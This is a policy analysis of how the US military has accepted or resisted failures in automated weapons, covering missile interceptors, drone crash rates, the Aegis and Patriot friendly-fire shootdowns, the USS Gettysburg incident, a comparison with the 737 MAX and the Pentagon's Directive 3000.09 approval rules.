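The hit rate was 62 percent before deployment and 60 percent at the end of 2023. The later tests were harder in some respects, since the 2017 target was the first to imitate an intercontinental missile. But none of them closely resembled a real attack, and Inside Defense reported that GAO had found the tests less than 50 percent operationally realistic.

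Crews would compensate by firing several interceptors at each warhead. If each has a 60 percent chance of hitting, independently of the others, at least one of four will hit 97 percent of the time. But the interceptors share designs and parts, so a fault that makes one miss could make all four miss. The agency did not test a salvo until March 2019, more than 14 years after deployment and 13 years behind schedule.

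In this case the Pentagon tolerated a mission failure. If an interceptor misses, the city under attack is no worse off than with no defence, unless leaders took greater risks because they trusted the system. That is a strong argument for fielding an imperfect system, but it does not show that fielding this one in 2004 was better than spending longer on the design.

### Drones that crashed more often

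In its early years, the Predator, a US Air Force drone, crashed far more often than crewed aircraft. Accident rates are usually given per 100,000 flight hours. The Air Force's most serious category is a Class A mishap, which at the time of most of these figures meant a death, a permanent total disability, the loss of an aircraft or at least $2 million in costs. The category excludes losses to enemy fire.

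| Aircraft | Period | Rate per 100,000 flight hours | What is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator drone | Fiscal 2001 to 2005 | 14.2 | Aircraft lost |
| U-2 spy plane | Fiscal 2001 to 2005 | 3.0 | Aircraft lost |
| A-10 attack jet | Fiscal 2001 to 2005 | 1.6 | Aircraft lost |
| F-16 fighter | Whole career | 3 to 4 | Class A mishaps |
| Large Air Force drones | Fiscal 2011 | 3.8 | Class A mishaps |
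| Reaper drone | Fiscal 2017 | 1.4 | Class A mishaps |
| Air Force drones | Fiscal 2023 | 2.9 | Class A mishaps |
| Crewed Air Force aircraft | Fiscal 2023 | 1.2 | Class A mishaps |
| US airlines | 2010s | 0.1 to 0.2 | Accidents of all kinds |

The figures for 2001 to 2005 come from an earlier study. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018) criticise its comparison as unfair in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates*. The Predator had flown only about 17,000 hours when the period began, whereas the A-10 had flown 3.8 million. New aircraft types crash more often because crews are still learning and engineers are still finding faults. Jaussi and Hoffmann argue that analysts should compare each type at the same point in its life, and they cite an earlier finding that the Predator's early record resembled that of the F-16.

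Drone accident rates fell with experience. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day* reported 13 Class A mishaps in fiscal 2011, a rate of 3.8 per 100,000 flight hours. Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018) reported that the larger and better-equipped Reaper had four in 292,000 hours in fiscal 2017, or about 1.4 per 100,000. Progress since then has been uneven. Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024) put the 2023 drone rate at about two and a half times the rate for crewed aircraft.

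Counting mishaps per flight hour also makes drones look safer than counting them per flight would. Hard landings are among the main causes of drone accidents, and a Reaper, which may circle for most of a day, lands rarely for the hours it flies. If a Reaper's flight lasts 15 hours and a fighter's lasts an hour and a half, a Reaper rate of 1.4 mishaps per 100,000 hours means one in roughly 5,000 flights, while a fighter rate of 3.5 means one in about 19,000.

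Both crewed and uncrewed military aircraft have far more accidents than airliners, even though the airline count includes passengers injured by turbulence. But not all civilian flying is as safe as the airlines. In *RPAs meet mission goals safe and on time*, the U.S. Air Force compared its drones' 3.23 losses per 100,000 hours with more than 12 accidents in general aviation, which includes private flying. This comparison also favored the military, because it counted only lost aircraft for the drones but accidents of every severity for general aviation. Still, civilian regulators let private pilots take risks that they would not let an airline take with its passengers.

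The biggest difference is that no crew dies when a drone crashes. A destroyed Predator and a destroyed F-16 each count as one Class A mishap, but the F-16's pilot may have died. At equal mishap rates, drones therefore cause much less harm to their own side. People on the ground don't benefit, because either aircraft could fall on them.

Having nobody aboard may also change how crews behave. In March 2013, a crew in North Dakota was flying a Predator drone over Afghanistan when a weather technician advised leaving ahead of a storm. Troops at an outpost were expecting an attack, so the crew and the technician agreed to keep the drone there for up to another half hour. Lightning probably struck it on the way out, and it crashed. Jaussi and Hoffmann suggest that the crew might have left sooner if they had been on board, although the Air Force's investigators did not list human factors as a cause.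 If the delay helped protect the outpost, risking the drone was sensible.

Remote pilots also have less information than pilots in a cockpit. In a 2016 accident in Nevada, a Reaper began an automatic climb that its pilot had not expected. The pilot used a command that turned off the autopilot and the automatic stall protection, then missed the warnings as the aircraft lost speed. A pilot on board might have felt the stall coming. Because some drones crash after a person switches the automation off, a drone's crash rate is a poor measure of its automation's reliability.

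The Air Force began using the Predator while it was still a technology demonstration and bought many early versions because commanders wanted it in combat. Studies that Jaussi and Hoffmann review link this haste to poor control stations, manuals and training. In this case, tolerance for crashes brought the Predator into service sooner, although people still flew it and chose its targets.

### The Tomahawk that might find the wrong ship

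In the 1980s the US Navy fielded an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile with a range of about 250 nautical miles. Near the target's expected position, the missile switched on a radar and searched. If it found a ship that matched its target criteria, it attacked without further human approval. Under the Pentagon's current definitions, it would fall near the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, because officers launched it at a ship they had located but the missile had to find that ship again by itself.

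The difficulty was that the missile, flying at about 480 knots, took roughly half an hour to cover its full range. In that time a warship moving at 30 knots could travel 15 nautical miles in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. Merchant ships and neutral or friendly warships might be in the same circle. The missile carried a receiver that could recognise some ships' radars, but this did not guarantee that it would hit the right ship, especially if the target kept its radar off.

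The Navy withdrew the original anti-ship Tomahawk in the mid-1990s without ever having fired it in combat, and converted many of the missiles to attack targets on land. Commanders were reluctant to use it at long range because it might hit the wrong ship, or find no ship at all and waste an expensive missile. But the Navy also had other reasons to withdraw it. The Soviet surface fleet, the missile's main target, had largely stopped being a threat, and the 1991 Gulf War had created demand for the land-attack version. The withdrawal is therefore only moderate evidence that the Navy refused to accept unintended engagements. It is better evidence that commanders would not rely on the missile without fresh information about where the target was. Operators can redirect the Navy's new anti-ship Tomahawk in flight through a data link.

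### The robots that stayed behind sandbags

In 2007 the US Army sent three armed ground robots, called SWORDS, to Iraq. Each was a small tracked vehicle with a machine gun, and a soldier drove it and fired the gun by remote control. The software did not choose targets. The Army had planned to send the robots in 2005, but safety work took longer than expected.

Commanders kept the armed robots in Iraq in fixed positions behind sandbags, and the robots never fired at an enemy. In 2008 Kevin Fahey, the official in charge of the Army's ground-force programmes, said that a gun had moved without a command. Press reports concluded that the Army had pulled the robots out of Iraq as a result. The Army then explained that they were still there and that the unintended movements had happened during earlier tests, from causes such as a loose wire. None of these movements involved an unplanned shot.

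This fault was minor compared with those of the missile interceptors. Nobody was hurt, and engineers had traced the problems before the robots left for Iraq. But a machine gun that swings round unexpectedly may point at the soldiers beside it, and Fahey worried that one bad accident could set armed robots back by a decade or more. The Army did not expand the programme. Safety was probably not the only reason, since a remote-controlled gun that stays behind sandbags can do little that a soldier there could not.

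### Software that had to do no harm first

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious from the force of a tight turn. The Air Force estimates that such crashes caused about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is about to become unavoidable and the pilot has not reacted, the software takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

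Its developers gave it three requirements in strict order: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last even though it was the system's purpose. A false alarm might make the aircraft pull up into another flying beside it, or spoil a low-level attack. Near-collisions are also so rare that even a low false-alarm rate could make most pull-ups needless. The software therefore waits until the last second or two to pull up. Acting earlier would prevent some crashes that it now misses, but it would also annoy pilots, who might then switch it off.

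Engineers began flying early versions of the automatic ground collision avoidance system on an experimental F-16 in the 1980s. American and Swedish teams tested a more advanced version in 1998, and a final series of tests ran from 2007 to 2010. The Air Force put the system into ordinary F-16s in 2014 and later into the F-35. On a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student blacked out in a turn and his F-16 dived. The system pulled the aircraft up while his instructor was shouting at him to recover. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots.

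If the software saved more than ten pilots in its first eight years or so, other pilots probably died because of the long wait before 2014. The Air Force waited partly out of caution, but it also had to find the money, and older F-16s lacked the digital flight controls the software needed. Still, the Air Force held software that could override its pilots to a standard at least as strict in spirit as a civilian regulator's, even though pilots were dying without it.

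### Which failures the Pentagon accepted

The Pentagon accepted mission failures more readily than other kinds. It fielded interceptors that missed in four out of ten tests, and Predators that crashed at several times the rate of crewed aircraft but had no crew aboard. Many of the 52 systems in the National Research Council's study also broke down more often than the Pentagon's requirements allowed, though that record includes both harmless breakdowns and ones that could have endangered troops.

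The Pentagon resisted harm to its own people much more strongly. The Army confined SWORDS over a hazard that had injured nobody, and the developers of the collision-avoidance system would rather it failed to prevent some crashes than caused one. But both systems were additions that the forces could do without for a while. Removing a weapon that already protects a ship or a base also endangers people, and air-defence crews have kept using weapons that shot down friendly aircraft.

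The evidence on civilians is weaker. The anti-ship Tomahawk might have killed merchant sailors, but it might also have killed allied crews, and the Navy had other reasons to give it up. Drone crashes also posed some risk to people living under the flight path, but the Class A count does not separate that risk from the loss of the aircraft.

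## What do the Aegis and Patriot shootdowns show?

The US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot are highly automated air-defence systems that entered service in the early 1980s and are still in use. Their crews have since shot down an Iranian airliner, a British bomber and two American fighters. Official inquiries recorded what the machines displayed, what the crews believed and what changed afterwards.

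### How the two systems decide to fire

An air-defence radar detects and follows an object, and the system's computers store its position, speed and height as a track. The crew or the software then has to decide what the object is, partly by using "identification friend or foe", or IFF. A transmitter sends out a radio signal, and a device on the aircraft replies with a code. There are several kinds of reply, called modes, and some are for military aircraft. Mode 3 is for civilian aircraft, but military aircraft can send it too, so it is weak evidence that an aircraft is civilian. A missing reply is also weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because the device on a friendly aircraft may be broken.

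On an Aegis ship, computers combine radar tracks with IFF replies and data from other ships, and display the result to sailors in a control room. The crew can decide on each shot, or they can write rules in advance, based on criteria such as speed, height and direction, and let the system fire at any track that meets those rules. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Aegis and Patriot among the weapons that can select and engage targets without a human under defined conditions. With a crew watching, they are operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

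A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several missile launchers and a control station with a small crew. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on the system as an engineering psychologist, much of it for the Army. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly. Patriot has to work much lower, among airliners and returning fighters, and Hawley considers its software too brittle for that, meaning it handles unusual or ambiguous situations badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

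### The seven minutes before Iran Air 655

In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The Pentagon then told captains in the Gulf that they did not have to be shot at before they could fire. It also warned pilots that a ship might fire on aircraft that approached it and ignored its radio calls. Captains could now fire on less evidence, which made ships safer but put passing aircraft at greater risk.

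On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, which appears in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. Times below are in GMT, and distances are in nautical miles from the ship.

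| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 6:47 | 47 miles away, sending a civilian code | An operator labels the track unknown, assumed enemy |
| 6:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet and climbing, civilian code only | An operator sees a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters and announces a possible F-14 |
| 6:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its commander it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. One officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and the captain raises a hand in acknowledgement |
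| 6:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Radio warnings bring no reply. The captain decides not to fire yet |
| 6:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | A sailor soon begins reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 6:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots | The captain fires two missiles |

The missiles killed all 290 people on board. Afterwards the ship reported that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots.

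The military code probably came from a different aircraft. The operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but his IFF equipment picked up replies only from a set distance, which did not update as the plane moved, so for almost 90 seconds he was still monitoring the airport. The weather that day let radio signals travel unusually far along the sea surface, so a reply from a fighter or transport parked there could have reached the ship. Aegis itself never linked the military code to the airliner.

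The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. The captain's large screens did not show altitude, so sailors had to read it from a smaller display on their own consoles. The air-warfare officer beside the captain passed on the reports without checking his own display, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. Two Navy medical specialists blamed stress and "scenario fulfilment". They thought the sailor who reported the descent may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit his belief that an F-14 was attacking. Fogarty thought the sailor might also have been calling out the shrinking distance, which others mistook for altitude. Some later analysts suspect that the crew confused two tracks, because Aegis had changed the airliner's track number shortly after take-off and the old number later belonged to another aircraft about 110 miles away.

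On the Vincennes, Aegis had the airliner's altitude, speed and transponder code right. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The crew believed each other over the system, and the screens made its best evidence hard to see. People often cite the shootdown as a warning about automation, but it was not a case of a crew trusting the system too much.

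Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that unlikely. In his view, the aircraft would have remained a possible enemy even if nobody had mentioned an F-14, because it was flying straight at the ship from a military airfield during a battle and would not answer. If he was right, better screens would not have saved the passengers, and the cause was the rule about when to shoot. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, however, judged the aircraft harmless. He knew that F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships, and his crew had detected no radar signals from this one. He also had less to fear, since the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

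Crowe was not a neutral judge. In his first public account, he said the airliner was diving, outside its air corridor and travelling at more than 500 miles per hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's findings contradicted all three points. Crowe also gave Iran most of the blame. In 1992 he acknowledged that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters when it fired.

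Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the large screens, making the IFF setting follow the selected track, and training crews with simulated airliners among the attackers. He recommended no change to the rules of engagement and no punishment. Crist sent the air-warfare officer a letter of censure, but Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. American courts later dismissed a lawsuit by victims' relatives. Crowe wanted Aegis cruisers to stay in the region as long as Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles threatened shipping there.

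The Navy discovered the display and IFF problems in combat because it had little earlier experience of using Aegis in battle. The danger to airliners was already known. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, and less than a month earlier another American warship had ordered a British Airways flight to turn, causing a near miss with a second civilian aircraft. Washington had decided to accept this danger to prevent another attack like the one on the USS Stark.

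### How the Army came to trust Patriot

Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel in the 1991 Gulf War. A ballistic missile arrives too fast for a crew to work through each step of an interception, so the US Army used Patriot's automatic mode.

Patriot's deadliest failure in that war was a false negative. On 25 February 1991 a Scud struck a barracks in Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers, and the battery there never fired. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds using a stored value for one tenth that was too small by about one ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours of continuous running, or 3.6 million tenths, the error had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the system searched for the missile in the wrong part of the sky.

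Specialists already knew about the timing error and had written a correction. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), which traces military accidents to how armed forces buy and develop software, nobody treated the upgrade as urgent because the specialists did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. The Army's technical staff had in effect tolerated the fault, but only because they misunderstood how soldiers were using the system.

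The Army was nevertheless very pleased with Patriot after the war. There had been anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft while Patriot was in automatic mode, but Hawley found that success led to complacency. In a 1992 paper, he warned of the dangers and urged the people developing the system and its training to be cautious about automatic mode. His warning had no effect, and the Army went on to reduce its crews' experience and training.

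### Patriot over Iraq in 2003

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The two men in the Tornado died instantly.

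The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British investigation, which found many contributory factors and did not rank them. Patriot classified missiles partly by how they flew. The Army had set its criteria broadly enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, though it could have narrowed them to the threat from Iraq, and the descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's IFF had also failed, probably because of a power loss that triggered no cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded the codes needed to check it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had limited information about other aircraft in the air.

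The Army had trained the Patriot crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. It had taught them to recognise general types of threat, but not to spot false alarms. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

A few days later a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American F-16. The pilot took the radar for an Iraqi one and fired on it, damaging the equipment but hurting nobody. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* groups this incident with the two shootdowns. Although the aircraft fired on the Patriot this time, Patriot's misidentification helped cause the incident.

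After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before a missile was launched. On 2 April the system reported a nonexistent ballistic missile, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. In Hawley's reconstruction, the Patriot missile turned on its seeker, searched for a ballistic missile, and detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk according to The Register (2004), died at once.

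The extra human check failed because the officer in charge of it did not know, or had forgotten, that changing the launchers' status would also release a missile. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success overall. It found that Patriot crews had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, intercepting eight and probably the ninth.

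Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. Patriots shot down two of those aircraft, so the false-positive rate was one in 20,500 if each flight counts as one chance to make a mistake. Yet two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. As in the earlier radar example, the two rates differ because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The board put the ratio at 4,000 to 1 and concluded that a largely automatic procedure, designed for heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for that war.

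If the average sortie lasted three hours, the Patriots destroyed about 1.6 friendly aircraft per 100,000 flight hours, the same rate at which the US Air Force was losing A-10 attack jets to accidents in those years. This average understates the danger to crews who flew near a Patriot, because many sorties went nowhere near one. Pilots also accept the risks of flying more readily than the risk of being shot down by their own side.

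The Pentagon had known about part of the problem. The board found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that the Pentagon had never put enough effort into fixing it. The board's members wrote that they were "puzzled" by this. Hawley's warning was also 11 years old by then. An officer on the Army's investigation read it afterwards and told him he had predicted everything that happened.

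Hawley calls such incidents "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures bound to happen in complicated systems whose parts affect one another in unexpected ways. *Machine Failing* rejects that label for Dhahran, because people understood the cause and a fix existed. The same objection applies to much of what happened in 2003. An engineer could have narrowed the missile criteria, and the battery could have waited for its radio equipment, although some accident with Patriot may have been inevitable. Hawley's own advice would have made little sense if these deaths had been unavoidable.

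After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so the rule nearly took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Air Force still controlled every Patriot shot in 2017.

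The Army changed less. It added oversight of engagement decisions and taught crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not go as scripted. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever the rules on human control.

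### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 Super Hornet over the Red Sea as it was coming in to land on the American carrier Harry S. Truman. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, had just fired drones and missiles at the ships in response to American air strikes. The cruiser's crew mistook the jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile. The jet's two airmen saw the cruiser's missile turn towards them and ejected in time.

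About a minute later, the cruiser fired a second missile at another Super Hornet. The pilot lit the afterburners, and the crew came close to ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) gives the distance as about 100 feet. Air Force Times reported that the cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. The strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

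The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes an IFF system that had failed repeatedly, in several ways, during the voyage. Link 16, the radio network American ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had also become unreliable and was out for about three hours on the evening of the shootdown. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar plane that might have helped was having trouble with its radar.

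A new watch had just taken over in the control room, and nobody had told its members about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). They wrongly believed that IFF and Link 16 were working and that all the friendly aircraft had landed. If both beliefs had been true, an unidentified object flying towards the carrier would very likely have been hostile. This was a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, although here the crew relied on the absence of an identification.

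They had also practiced little with the rest of the strike group. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had rejoined it three days before the shootdown. The Navy had planned a ten-day exercise for the whole group before the deployment but cut it to two days because it lacked a supply ship to refuel the group. Nobody from the cruiser helped plan that night's air strikes, so its sailors did not properly understand when the jets would return.

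Accounts differ on how much to blame the equipment. The Navy's summary of the investigation, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives three causes, all human: too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and too few people on the cruiser who spoke up forcefully. The Aviationist reported that no mechanical failure had contributed, although the same article describes the IFF malfunction. The investigators held the captain responsible because other information available to him showed that the jets were friendly, but they also listed the faulty IFF and Link 16 among the conditions he should have understood and dealt with.

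The Navy relieved the captain of command about a month after the shootdown. It also started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million to correct deficiencies in Aegis. That sum covers more than the faults aboard the Gettysburg, because the Navy found the same IFF problem across its fleet. More than 30 of its surface warships had taken part in the region's fighting over about two years.

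Some of this was known in advance, but not to the people who needed to know. Sailors had seen the IFF fail, and the strike group had done little about it. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the cumulative risk from worn equipment and unpractised crews. The Pentagon has rules on accepting known hazards, but no one aboard or ashore appears to have weighed these faults together before the Gettysburg went into battle.

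### Mistakes with less explanation

Other countries' air defences have also shot down the wrong aircraft, but there is usually much less public evidence about why. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defences, examines Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 alongside Iran Air 655 and the Patriot losses. Iranian missiles destroyed flight 752 near Tehran in January 2020 and killed 176 people, and Iran admitted it three days later. The explanation comes mainly from Iran, which blamed the missile crew. It said the crew had moved the launcher without realigning the radar, which made the airliner seem to come from another direction, and had then fired without permission.

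Three days after the Gettysburg shot down the Super Hornet, an Azerbaijan Airlines jet crashed in Kazakhstan after being damaged over Russia, killing 38 people. President Vladimir Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near it. He mentioned a Ukrainian drone in the area and technical failures in the air-defence system, but gave too little detail to show what had failed.

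In March 2026, early in the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely. The US military first blamed Kuwait's air defences, but later press reports pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. If those reports are correct, the incident is evidence about confusion in a crowded sky but not about automated ground defences.

### Did the Navy use automation better than the Army?

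The Army and the Navy have both had highly automated air defences since the 1980s, which makes them a useful test of whether training and doctrine can prevent automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare how the Army uses Patriot with how the Navy uses Aegis in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They find that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that choices about doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into an organisation. They conclude that organisations can reduce this bias, although mishaps remain possible.

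The comparison fits 2003 well. The Army had taught its crews to trust Patriot, then ran it in a mode where it fired unless they intervened. The Navy had learned from the Vincennes, where the sailors had erred even though the computer was right, so its remedies concentrated on helping people read and question the data. In the 36 years between the Vincennes and Gettysburg shootdowns, no Aegis ship is publicly known to have shot down a friendly or civilian aircraft.

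That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because Aegis ships rarely fought off air attacks in those years, whereas Patriot batteries in 2003 had thousands of friendly aircraft flying around them during a missile campaign. When Aegis crews did face sustained attacks in the Red Sea, from late 2023, they went more than a year before making a mistake much like the Army's. In both cases, a faulty IFF system helped lead the crew to mistake a returning jet for an incoming missile, and the crew lacked reliable information about which other aircraft were flying.

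Kahn and colleagues expected some mishaps to get through, so the Gettysburg shootdown doesn't refute them. But it suggests that good practice depends on the particular crew and time, and that a navy can't count on it after cutting a ten-day exercise to two days. Keeping people in charge of firing didn't prevent the mistakes either, since the captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg both decided to fire and were wrong.

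### What regulators did about the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a useful civilian comparison because automation also contributed to its two crashes. After the first, off Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA told airlines how pilots should respond if the software pushed the nose down, while Boeing worked on a fix. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still did not ground the aircraft, and the second crash happened in Ethiopia in March 2019.

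China grounded the MAX the next day, European regulators a day later, and the FAA the day after that. US airlines could not carry passengers on it again until the FAA approved a redesigned system in November 2020, 20 months after the grounding. The new software compares two sensors instead of relying on one, and it can no longer push the nose down repeatedly. Pilots also had to train for the failure in a simulator.

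The FAA's behaviour between the MAX crashes was similar to the Pentagon's. Its officials knew of a potentially fatal hazard and wrongly judged that a warning and a future fix were enough. In both the MAX and Patriot cases, drastic restrictions came only after a second loss. The Air Force's 2003 order arguably came faster than the FAA's restriction, after three deaths and within two weeks of the first.

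The aftermaths were much less alike. Boeing had to satisfy the FAA, and then foreign regulators who did their own checks, before the MAX could return. No outside body had to approve a corrected Patriot, and 14 years later Hawley was still seeing similar errors in tests. In the Gettysburg's case, the Navy found an IFF problem across its fleet. That kind of shared software fault had grounded every MAX in the world, but the Navy kept its ships fighting while contractors repaired the code. The Truman stayed on deployment until May 2025, through further Houthi attacks. If the carrier had been unprotected, those attacks could have killed far more people than the Gettysburg had endangered.

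## Who approves an autonomous weapon, and how much error does the law of war allow?

Three senior Pentagon officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before the US military can formally develop them, and three officials must approve them again before troops use them. These rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. If Patriot were a new weapon, it would probably need neither approval, because the directive exempts most air defences. It would still need a legal review, but the law of war does not set a permitted error rate.

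### Which weapons need senior approval

A programme manager with a new weapon first has to work out whether the directive applies. It doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, or anything that is not a weapon system. If software that picks targets for an officer doesn't count as a weapon system, it needs no approval under the directive, however many strikes depend on it.

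The manager then has to establish whether anyone intends the weapon to choose its own targets. The Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no mode "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Because the test is what the Pentagon intends, a weapon that only policy stops from choosing targets needs no senior review until somebody wants to let it do so. Commanders need approval to make that change, though it might require only a new setting or a software update.

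The Pentagon also exempts some autonomous weapons. These include weapons that defend a base, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that arrive very fast or in large numbers. An operator must supervise them, and they may target only equipment, not people. Supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and ships in the same way are exempt too, as are autonomous systems that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

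Patriot and Aegis fit the exemption for defending bases and ships. The exemption covers only weapons used against materiel, but a crewed aircraft counts as materiel, so this limit would not have helped the airmen whom Patriots killed in 2003. The exemption is sensible if a ship could not otherwise stop a salvo of missiles, and air defences still go through ordinary testing and legal review. But it exempts the autonomous weapons with the best-documented record of hitting the wrong aircraft from the Pentagon's most senior check. That check is mainly for offensive weapons, such as a drone that searches an area for radars and attacks the ones it finds, and for any autonomous weapon meant to fire at people.

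The exemptions in the 2012 directive were narrower. They did not cover the defence of uncrewed vehicles, for example. The directive also required designers of armed drones to prevent semi-autonomous weapons from choosing new targets if they lost contact with their operators. The 2023 version drops that instruction. This probably changes little, because a drone meant to choose new targets after losing contact is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition and needs approval anyway. But the directive no longer includes an explicit instruction for engineers to prevent a drone from doing so unintentionally.

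### What the officials have to see

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the review before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the review before fielding. The table lists the main points they must verify.

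| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations with the actual controls, tactics and training confirm this |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon finishes within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator | No separate item |
| Bystanders | The design and the plan for using it account for risks to non-targets | No separate item |
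| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests assess reliability and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The Pentagon added the item on bystanders in 2023, along with the limit on area. The 2012 version mentioned only time.

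Formal development starts fairly late. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 rewrite, told Breaking Defense that the directive prohibits no particular weapon and does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work and field experiments. But fielding includes any operational use of a prototype, so the Pentagon can't send an autonomous weapon into combat without the second review by calling it an experiment.

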